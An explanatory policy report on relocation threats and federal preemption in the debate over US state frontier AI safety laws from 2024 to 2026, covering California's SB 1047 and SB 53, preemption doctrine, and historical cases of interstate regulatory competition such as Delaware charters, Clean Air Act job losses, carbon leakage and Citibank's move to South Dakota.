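# Relocation threats and federal preemption in the fight over US state frontier AI laws, 2024 to 2026

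## State power, federal preemption and where AI companies are based

Since 2024 several American states have tried to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a milder one in 2025, which he signed. New York has since adopted its own law. Opponents have relied on two main arguments. The first is the relocation threat, a warning by a company or on its behalf that it will move staff, headquarters or investment if the rule passes. The second is a call for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, usually because, they say, no company can follow a "patchwork" of different state laws at once.

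Arguments about relocation and preemption also arise outside AI. Whenever one jurisdiction regulates an activity and its neighbors do not, the activity may move, and someone has to decide whether a higher level of government should step in.

### What a frontier AI law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text.

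Those large developers must publish a safety framework. It must explain how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they do about it, how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and how they handle risks from models they use only in-house. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees working on these risks who report a serious danger.

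The law does not require anyone to approve a model before its release. It also leaves most of the substance to developers, who must set and publish their own danger thresholds. It has some force because a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, and the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, which it defines by the size and cause of the harm. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share price does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes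 harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

### Distant harm, local jobs

That definition applies wherever the victims are, so fifty people injured in Ohio or India count the same as fifty in Fresno. Roughly one American in nine lives in California, so if a disaster struck Americans at random, about eight in nine of the victims would live in other states. The economic harm from regulating is much more concentrated in California. Engineers who work in San Francisco pay California income tax and spend their salaries there, and the state loses that tax and spending if their employer leaves.

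*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), starts from a strand of economic theory that assigns each issue to the most local government that can manage it and bear the full effects of its own policy. A state regulating frontier AI does not bear the full effects. It gets a small share of the safety benefit while risking local jobs, which should push it toward too little regulation. But it also passes some of the compliance cost to customers and shareholders elsewhere, who cannot vote in its elections, and that should push it toward too much. Fu and Phillips-Robins stress the second problem. They consider model development the part of AI with the strongest case for federal rules, because they see it as a national market with huge up-front costs and low costs for each extra customer. Even so, they judged in September 2025 that sweeping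 preemption was unnecessary for the time being, because the feared conflicts between state laws on developers had not appeared.

The theory does not establish which of the two pressures is stronger, because that depends on how readily companies move and how much states fear they will.

### How federal law displaces state law

States can legislate on AI without permission from Congress. They hold the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, and may use it unless the Constitution or a federal law stops them. One constitutional limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, a court-made restriction on state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade. Federal law can displace state law because the Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service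 primer, divides this displacement into express, field and conflict preemption.

Express preemption is the simplest kind, in which Congress writes it into the statute. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it included a clause barring states from regulating fares, routes and services. The Supreme Court later used that clause to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on fare advertising.

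Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts infer states may not regulate it. A state law can be preempted on this ground even when it agrees with federal law. In 1941, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law requiring foreigners to register with the state and carry a card, because federal law already had a complete registration scheme.

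Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, federal law requires makers of generic drugs to use the same label as the brand-name product. Patients who sued these manufacturers under state law for failing to add stronger warnings lost, because the manufacturers could not have changed the labels on their own without breaking federal law.

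For AI, express preemption has attracted most of the attention because field and conflict preemption both require a body of federal law on the subject, and Congress has so far enacted very little on frontier models.

A moratorium can ban states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set time without putting federal rules in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors, and they add that Congress has nearly always supplied a replacement. The required scheme may be minimal, though. Adkins and colleagues explain that the Court accepted the airline clause, which reads like an order to the states, because it could treat the clause as giving airlines a federal right to set fares and routes subject only to federal constraints. A moratorium's validity would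 depend a good deal on how Congress drafted it.

### Floors, ceilings and executive orders

When Congress sets a standard, it also decides how far states may go beyond it. A federal floor is a minimum, so states may be stricter. The Clean Water Act sets a floor, as ChangeLab Solutions notes in a memo on preemption, and states have adopted tighter water standards. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. In a case about airbags, the Supreme Court found that federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. People injured in a car without a driver's airbag therefore could not use state law to argue that the maker should have installed one.

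Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that mistaken or outdated rules are easier to correct under a federal floor than under a federal ceiling. A state that spots the mistake can act on it under a floor, whereas a ceiling leaves the decision to one institution, and the error stays if Congress or the agency loses interest. The free-market reply is that this finality is the attraction of a ceiling, since a manufacturer can plan around a single known rule. Both points have some force for AI, because the technology changes quickly, which makes an outdated ceiling more likely, and a developer typically offers the same model nationwide, which makes a single rule more valuable.

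SB 53 makes a small concession to federal law, but only on incident reporting. California's emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead of the state's, provided that the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

A president cannot preempt state AI laws without Congress. An executive order states the administration's policy and directs federal officials, but it is not a statute. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, concludes that President Trump's order of December 2025 did not and could not preempt any state AI law. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, gave Vermont's legislators the same advice and added that a federal regulation can preempt state law. But an agency needs authority from Congress to issue a binding regulation. An order can still direct government lawyers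 to sue a state, or tell agencies to look for grants they can withhold. A state may well give way under that pressure, but its law stands until the legislature repeals it or a court blocks it.

### Which rules a company can escape by moving

A location-based rule binds a company because it operates or is chartered in the state. For example, an emissions limit on power plants in California does not apply to a plant in Nevada. A market-based rule binds a company because it does business with people in the state, wherever the company is based. The standard example is California's pork rule, which bans the sale in California of meat from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures, and so affects Iowa farmers who have no presence in the state. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2023. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues against reading too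 much into that decision, because AI is tied to interstate commerce and speech in ways that pork is not.

SB 53 looks much more like the pork rule than the power plant rule. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on computing power, not on where a company has its head office or trains its models. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin but kept selling to Californians would still meet the definition and have to publish the same framework. The whistleblower provisions are a partial exception because they belong to California's Labor Code, and employment law usually depends on where people work. To avoid the rest of the law, the company would probably also have to stop selling to Californians.

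The effect of a relocation threat therefore depends on the rule. A company can escape a location-based rule by moving. If the rule is market-based, moving punishes the state but doesn't free the company, which has to turn to the courts or Congress instead. Food manufacturers faced this problem in 2014, when Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Leaving Vermont would not have helped them, because the law applied to what they sold there and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred state labeling rules and substituted a far weaker federal one.

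Economists have a measure for the movement itself. Leakage is regulated activity shifting to a place without the rule, so that the rule reduces less of it overall than it does at home. The term comes from climate policy, where the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate change, divides the rise in emissions outside the countries that act by the fall inside them. That ratio is the leakage rate:

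leakage rate = increase elsewhere ÷ decrease at home

If activity falls by 100 units at home and rises by 60 elsewhere, the leakage rate is 60% and the rule has cut total activity by 40 units. If the rate is above 100%, the rule has increased the total. Leakage can happen without any company relocating. In the climate case, lower demand for fuel in one country cuts the world price, so people in other countries burn more. The nearest equivalent in AI would be customers switching to a developer that the rule does not cover.

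Leakage can occur between states as well as between countries. California's greenhouse gas statute, as reproduced by the National Agricultural Law Center, defines it as a reduction in emissions inside the state that is offset by an increase outside. Leakage is hard to measure. IEMAC (2022), the committee that advises California on its carbon market, compared power plants with matched controls and found that California's gas plants were running less in daylight hours while coal plants in neighboring states ran more in the evening. This pattern is consistent with leakage, but the committee also named the 2012 closure of a large Californian nuclear plant and the rapid growth of solar power as likely contributors. Counts of AI jobs leaving California are similarly hard to interpret, because some of those jobs would have left without any law.

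Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* separates leakage of carbon from leakage of production or investment, and a similar distinction is useful for AI laws too. Suppose a developer moves 1,000 jobs from California to Texas but remains subject to SB 53 because it still sells in California. Leakage of employment is 100%, while leakage of the risky activity that the law is meant to control is close to zero. A governor may care a great deal about the lost jobs, but they are not evidence that the safety rule has failed.

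### Where the developers are

Four of the leading American developers have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area: OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, have theirs in the Seattle area of Washington State. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which is based in Texas. The main foreign competitors, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are in China.

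California has AI companies' head offices and a large share of their researchers, and a relocation threat puts both at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, and much of the computing happens in other states, for example at OpenAI's data center complex in Abilene, Texas, and xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee.

### Main events, 2024 to 2026

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047.
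- July 2025: the US Senate strips a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1, a defeat that Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) recalls.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the country according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws.
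- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- March 2026: the White House asks Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws, in the chronology of Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.
- 9 April 2026: xAI sues Colorado over its AI law.
- 4 June 2026: two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, release the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
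- September 2026: a Senate draft that would override state AI laws becomes public, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

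## How states competed over regulation before AI

Long before AI, economists and lawyers disagreed about whether competition between states for people and companies leads to better or worse laws. A relocation threat works only if states compete this way. The fear of a "race to the bottom" is also one of the older arguments for federal law.

### People who move to the government they want

The optimistic theory starts with *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956). Economists of the time saw no market-like way to decide how much a government should spend on shared services, because anyone asked how much they want a police force has a reason to understate it and let others pay. Tiebout argued that, at the local level, people show what they want by moving to the town whose services and taxes suit them. In one of his examples, lifeguards across the country win higher wages, and taxes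 rise in towns with beaches. Residents who hardly swim then weigh the tax saving against the cost of moving inland. If enough of them go, the country ends up employing fewer lifeguards, much as it would if beachgoers paid for lifeguards themselves.

Tiebout's model needs strong assumptions. It assumes that households move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so they never have to follow a job. It also assumes that no town's services help or harm people in neighboring towns. Tiebout knew that this last assumption often fails. For example, a town gains when its neighbor sprays trees against Dutch elm disease. He thought some merging of governments might be justified where such effects are large. He also thought the theory applied "with less force" to states.

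Tiebout's model applies even less well to the regulation of companies. In his towns, the people who move are the ones who use and pay for local services, so their departure is evidence about what residents want. When a state regulates a company, the company may move while the people the rule protects stay, so its departure shows only that it expected to be better off elsewhere.

### Delaware and the market for charters

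A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law then governs the relationship between its managers and its shareholders. Corporate charter law is an extreme case of a location-based rule because a company can escape a state's charter law without moving any employees. More large public companies have long incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, and their fees pay for a substantial part of its budget.

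William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that states weaken shareholder protections to attract companies, because managers choose where to incorporate and states want the fees. He called this a "race for the bottom", with Delaware in the lead, and wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had overlooked how investors would react. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and a bidder could buy them cheaply and replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to choose a state whose law investors like.

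Winter's argument depends on the people at risk being able to pay less when they expect harm. Shareholders can do this when they buy shares. People who might die in an attack with an AI-designed pathogen have no such transaction with the developer, and most have never bought anything from it. Even if Winter was right about corporate charters, his argument gives little reason to expect competition between states to produce good safety rules.

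### Revesz against the race to the bottom

Environmental lawyers applied Cary's argument to factories. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, a chapter by the law professor Richard Revesz, describes the supposed race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two states both want clean air. Either can attract a factory from the other by relaxing its standards, so both relax them. Neither gains a factory, and both have dirtier air.

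Revesz doubted that this was the normal outcome. In a 1992 article, and again in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), he argued that a state competing for factories is selling the right to locate there. Most people think competition among sellers is good, so anyone who thinks it is bad here has to explain why this case is different.

He also relied on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. In the model, states compete for capital, which raises local wages, by choosing a tax rate and an environmental standard. Each state taxes companies only enough to cover the services it gives them, and tightens its standard until slightly cleaner air would cost residents as much in lost wages as they are willing to pay for it. In the model this is also the best result for society, because the same residents breathe the air and earn the wages.

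The model assumes that large plants have no cost advantage over small ones and that nobody has market power. Revesz accepted that the result can fail without those assumptions, but thought standards could then be either too lax or too strict. A company with enough market power to affect prices can extract a standard that is too lax, which a federal floor would help prevent. A state with market power can impose one that is too strict, which a federal ceiling would help prevent. Frontier AI has a handful of very large companies and a state that many of their researchers do not want to leave, so the theory does not predict whether California's standards would be too lax or too strict.

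His last objection was that if Congress set pollution standards, states could still compete by cutting taxes or weakening other rules, and only complete federal control would stop them. This seems less of a problem for AI safety, because a tax cut to attract a laboratory mostly costs the state's own residents, while a weaker safety rule also puts people elsewhere at risk.

Peter Swire, a law professor who criticized Revesz in 1996, distinguished a "race to laxity" from a "race to undesirability". Competition may lower standards without making anyone worse off if the old standards were too strict. Counting weakened bills or departed companies therefore cannot show whether competition did harm.

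Revesz was much more open to federal regulation of pollution that crosses state lines. The polluting state keeps the jobs while its neighbors bear part of the damage, and he considered this a compelling reason for federal regulation wherever states cannot easily bargain with each other. But he wanted the federal rule to target the pollution that crosses borders, which the Clean Air Act of 1970 did badly. The act limited the pollution in local air, and a state could meet the limit by letting its plants build taller chimneys that sent the smoke downwind. The number of chimneys in the country higher than 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

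Revesz's reasoning suggests that the best argument for a federal AI safety law, even if states never race to the bottom, is that most victims of a disaster would probably live outside the state that regulated the developer.

### Factories under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act also gave economists a good way to measure how industry responds when rules differ from place to place. Under the 1970 amendments, every county either met or failed a national standard for each of four pollutants. Plants that emitted a pollutant faced much stricter rules in counties that failed the standard for it. A company making a large new investment in one of those counties had to install state-of-the-art control equipment and, from 1977, arrange an offsetting cut in emissions from another source in the county.

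Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, combined counties' regulatory status with 1.75 million observations of manufacturing plants from 1967 to 1987. To help separate the effect of the rules from recessions, oil shocks and industry's drift toward the South, he compared polluting plants with cleaner plants in the same county, and the growth of individual plants under strict and looser rules. Over the first 15 years, strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties, or 3.4% of the country's manufacturing jobs. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 118,000 to 1.07 million jobs. He also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but the intervals for both include zero.

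Greenstone could not tell how many of these jobs moved to other counties, how many went abroad and how many disappeared. His method also counts a job twice if it moves from a strict county to a lenient one. If 100 jobs make that move, the gap between the two counties grows by 200. If all the lost activity had moved to lenient counties, the true loss in the strict counties would have been half his estimate, and the country would have lost nothing. He doubted that it had all moved, because counties often changed status, so a new site might not stay lenient, and because a steel or paper mill is expensive to abandon.

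Greenstone found similar results when he looked only at plants that operated throughout each period he compared, so the effect did not come only from plants opening or closing. A company can respond to a rule by growing more slowly without moving, and a count of relocations would miss that.

*Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the timing of the job losses. It found no significant effect on manufacturing employment between 1969 and 1976, and a loss of about 500,000 jobs between 1978 and 1988. Greenstone had inferred each county's status from pollution monitors, while the 2025 paper used the official designations. The two could differ before 1978 because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged groups of neighboring counties together, so a clean county could fail because of a dirty neighbor.

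By 1978, Congress had tightened the rules for new and expanding plants, and the EPA had begun to judge counties one by one. The number of counties failing the standard for airborne particles fell from 2,069, about two-thirds of the total, to 433. Cropper and colleagues cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes. But it makes sense that a rule covering two-thirds of counties would push little industry elsewhere, since companies had few other places to go.

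### Electricity from across the border

Power plants in several northeastern states have had to buy permits for their carbon dioxide emissions since 2009, under a carbon market called the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Plants in neighboring states outside the scheme don't have to, and they can send power over the same grid. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used data on generation and transmission to show that coal plants inside the scheme ran less and gas plants in those neighboring states ran more, even though compliance was cheap.

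Estimates of this leakage vary widely. *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), an earlier conference version of the same research, found that a quarter to a third of the reductions leaked, with more power coming from Pennsylvania and Ohio. *The impact of climate policy on fossil fuel consumption* (Yan, 2021) estimated that the program cut emissions by 4.8 million tons a year in the regulated states and raised them by 3.5 million tons in nearby ones, a leakage rate of about 73%. *How Regional Policies Reduce Carbon Emissions in Electricity Markets* (Zhou and Huang, 2021) put the rate between 43% and 86%.

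All of these estimates leave the program with some overall benefit, partly because gas emits less carbon than coal. But they differ by a factor of about three, even though they cover a single policy in an industry with excellent data on each plant. Nobody measures AI development this closely, so a precise leakage rate for a state AI law would be hard to trust.

This happened without any power plant moving, because utilities bought electricity from existing plants over existing lines. California tried to prevent it through its carbon market. As IEMAC explains, companies that import electricity into California must also buy permits for the associated emissions, so the rule covers power sold in the state even when it is generated elsewhere. Sellers can still partly avoid the rule. A supplier with both hydroelectric and coal power can assign the hydroelectric power to California and sell the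 coal power to someone else, without changing its emissions.

Leakage differs in other industries. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on carbon markets around the world. Forecasting models put leakage at 27% on average, with estimates ranging from slightly below zero to 90%. Studies of what happened after the markets began found little effect on international trade in goods, but they did find that companies shifted investment away from regulated places, especially in industries with little expensive plant. This happened even in China's pilot schemes, where permits cost only about $5 a ton.

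A frontier developer's offices are easier to move than a steel mill, which is a reason to take relocation threats seriously. The carbon research also suggests looking for the effect in new projects, because a company that wants to avoid a rule will often put its next project elsewhere and leave the existing one where it is.

### Citibank goes to South Dakota

Companies sometimes carry out their threats to relocate. In the late 1970s, New York capped credit card interest rates while inflation raised banks' own borrowing costs, and Citibank was losing heavily on its cards.

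In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal banking law let a nationally chartered bank charge customers in any state the interest rate permitted in its home state. The case involved a Nebraska bank that offered credit cards to people in Minnesota at a rate above Minnesota's cap. Minnesota had written a market-based rule, meant to protect borrowers in the state from any lender, but for national banks federal law replaced it with a location-based one.

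South Dakota removed its cap on interest rates in 1980 and passed a law inviting Citibank in. At the time, federal law required a state's permission before an out-of-state bank holding company could open a bank there. Citibank moved its card business to Sioux Falls in 1981, and the operation grew to roughly 3,000 employees. Delaware passed a similar law in 1981, and other banks set up card businesses there.

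New York lost the jobs, and Citibank could now charge New Yorkers higher rates from South Dakota. This was close to the full race to the bottom that Revesz doubted. But Citibank kept its headquarters in New York and moved only the part of the business that gained from moving. A bank can also process card payments almost anywhere, whereas frontier AI research is much harder to relocate. And the move would have been pointless if New York's cap had still applied to every lender with customers in the state.

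### California's cars

California's vehicle emission rules are the opposite case. A carmaker that closes its California factory still has to meet California's standards for every new car it sells there.

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, took this as the model for what he called the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). When a large, rich market adopts a strict product standard, manufacturers would usually rather meet it than give up the sales. Once they have paid to redesign their products, they may want other governments to adopt the same standard, because rivals that have not done so would then have to. Vogel described how German carmakers, who already met American limits on the cars they exported, supported stricter limits in Europe.

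The effect occurs only if the market is too valuable to leave and the rule is market-based, meaning it applies to any company that sells there, wherever the company is located. It also helps if making one version for everyone is cheaper than making two. Frontier models fit this last condition well, at least for rules about how developers train and test them.

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that the car industry first opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to copy. It asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own limits. Congress authorized federal emission rules in 1965, and in 1967 it overrode the states' rules but allowed California alone to seek a waiver. The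 industry had learned that it could tolerate two standards but not more. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to copy California's standards but not to write a third set.

A waiver depends on continued support in Washington. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions canceling three of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to phase out new gasoline cars. California sued the same day.

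### What it would take to make a company leave

A hypothetical example shows why the type of rule matters so much. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees in a state, and a new rule would cost it $20 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, that cost is worth $20 million ÷ 0.10 = $200 million today. Moving would cost $150,000 per employee, or $450 million in total. The company would have to spend $450 million to save $200 million, so it would stay even if it told the legislature it would leave.

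Now suppose the rule costs $60 million a year, a present value of $600 million. If the rule is location-based, the company leaves because doing so saves it $150 million. It would break even on leaving if the rule cost $45 million a year.

If the rule is market-based, the company would pay the $450 million to move and still owe $60 million a year. Its choice is whether to keep selling in the state. It does better to comply if customers there bring in $200 million of profit a year before the cost of the rule, and to stop selling to them if they bring in $40 million. It can stop selling there without moving anyone.

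The location-based calculation still leaves out the value of being where the company is. A developer in San Francisco can hire from its rivals, and its founders can meet investors without getting on a plane. Let c be the yearly cost of the rule, v the yearly value of the present location compared with the best alternative, M the one-time cost of moving and r the discount rate. Under a location-based rule, the company leaves if

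(c − v) ÷ r > M

If the location is worth $25 million a year to the company, a rule that costs it $60 million a year no longer gives it a financial reason to leave. Moving would save a net $35 million a year, which has a present value of $350 million, less than the $450 million cost of moving. The rule would now have to cost $70 million a year, up from $45 million, for the company to break even by moving.

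Legislators cannot observe v, and the company has an incentive to understate it. A company that would leave at $70 million a year loses little by warning that it will leave at $30 million. Such a threat is therefore weak evidence that the company will leave, although some threats are real, as Citibank's was.

M applies only to people the company already employs, not to new hires. If the burden of a location-based rule grows with the number of staff in the state, a company with 3,000 employees there might well hire its next 3,000 elsewhere, even if it would never move the existing staff.

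### When Congress took over

Companies that cannot escape a state rule by moving have often asked Congress to replace it. The table shows the results for several products and industries.

| Subject | What states did first | Federal action | What replaced state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | California set limits in the early 1960s, and others considered them | 1965 and 1967 | Federal limits, with a waiver for California |
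| Airline fares and routes | States regulated flights within their borders | 1978 | Mostly market competition; federal safety rules remained |
| Nutrition labels | Many considered bills in the late 1980s | 1990 | A strict federal label, which states could enforce but not change |
| Labels on genetically modified food | Vermont passed a law in 2014 | 2016 | A much weaker federal label |
| Nuclear reactor safety | Very little | From the start of the industry | Federal licensing and inspection |

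Where states did regulate first, they usually had only a few years before Congress acted. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress is most likely to act after conflicting state laws start to appear but before they are well established. By then an industry may fear many state rules more than one federal rule, and can make a deal with supporters of regulation. Major preemption laws have therefore tended to draw support from both parties.

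Legislators reached such a deal on nutrition labels. Food companies wanted Congress to override state rules, state officials feared weak federal rules enforced from a distance, and the administration of George H. W. Bush doubted that preemption was needed. The administration accepted preemption after legislators drafted strict federal rules and let the states enforce them.

Vermont's law on genetically modified food had the opposite outcome. It was the only such law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed versions that would take effect if enough other states did the same. Fu and Phillips-Robins stress that the law was also weak on its merits, because experts broadly agreed that the food carried no additional risk. They think a single unusual state should worry Congress only if its rule is badly flawed and likely to become the national standard in practice. Opponents of a state AI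 law would therefore need to show that it is flawed as well as different from other states' laws.

Federal control has not always meant lighter regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration both apply uniform national rules, and critics accuse them of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. An AI company that asks the federal government to preempt state laws could end up with a single regulator able to block its products nationwide.

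Congress has occasionally taken power from the states without putting much in its place. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 came close to this, but the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a closer precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws. It barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years and created no federal tax instead. Congress repeatedly renewed the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

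## SB 1047 and the warning that AI companies would leave California, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care that their models did not help cause a catastrophe. Investors, companies and members of Congress warned that it would drive AI out of California. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

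How seriously to take the warnings depends on whom the bill covered. Several opponents assumed that a company could escape it by leaving California, but very little in the bill's text supports that.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

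Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down. It also had to adopt a written safety protocol describing how it would test the model for dangers and when it would shut the model down. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled, not to weights already released to the public.

Before releasing the model, the developer then had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight. Similarly grave harms also counted. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model, or use it in-house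 for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance.

The bill also required developers to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. It barred them from preventing employees from telling the state about violations or unreasonable risks, and from punishing employees who did. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing to train a covered model.

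The attorney general could sue for violations and seek damages, court orders and penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, that would have been up to $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for later ones.

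SB 1047 went further than SB 53 because a developer could have fully followed its own protocol and still broken the law if the protocol was poor. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies training similarly powerful models.

### Whom it covered

The definition of a developer mattered most to the argument about relocation. It covered any person that "performs the initial training of a covered model", or that fine-tunes one on the scale described above, regardless of where the company had its headquarters, staff or computers. Wiener usually described the bill as applying to developers that do business in California, but the final text did not contain even that limit, so read literally it applied equally to companies in Austin, Beijing and San Francisco.

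California could not have enforced it that widely. A state court can generally hear a case against an outside company only if the company has some relevant connection to the state, and the dormant Commerce Clause would have been a further obstacle. So Wiener's description of how the law would have worked was probably fair. California could have enforced the law against a company selling to Californians, much as it can regulate Iowa's pork producers, but a company with no customers, staff or offices in the state would have had a strong case against enforcement.

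Some people outside the legislature noticed how far the bill reached. One commenter on Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, suggested that Washington, Massachusetts or Texas could win AI business by not passing such a bill. Someone replied that leaving California might not be enough and "you'd need to leave America". Leaving the country would not have changed the bill's definition, though it would have made enforcement much harder.

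Setting up a subsidiary in another state would not have reliably protected a company from liability either. The bill would have required courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would frustrate the recovery of penalties.

### Amendments and votes

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on May 21. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed that spring covered any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations or performed about as well as one that had. Wiener later added the $100 million condition to exempt startups.

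He made larger changes in mid-August. According to *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, he removed the criminal penalty for lying to the state about safety plans, dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division and added a protection for smaller open-source developers. In place of the division, the final bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. Another amendment replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

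Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 the next day.

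### Who said that companies would leave

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made one of the earliest and boldest predictions. In an interview the firm published on June 19, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said that most startups would "simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries". He also thought that liability for other people's misuse of a model would push development "underground or offshore". The firm ran a campaign website against the bill, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

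Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter that more than 140 founders signed. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Politico, June 21, 2024) quoted their warning that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". Unlike most of the other warnings, the letter also gave a reason why companies might leave, claiming that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden" and that this created a huge incentive to move.

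Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener in an August 7 letter that there was a real risk companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited Meta's recent decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe as a precedent.

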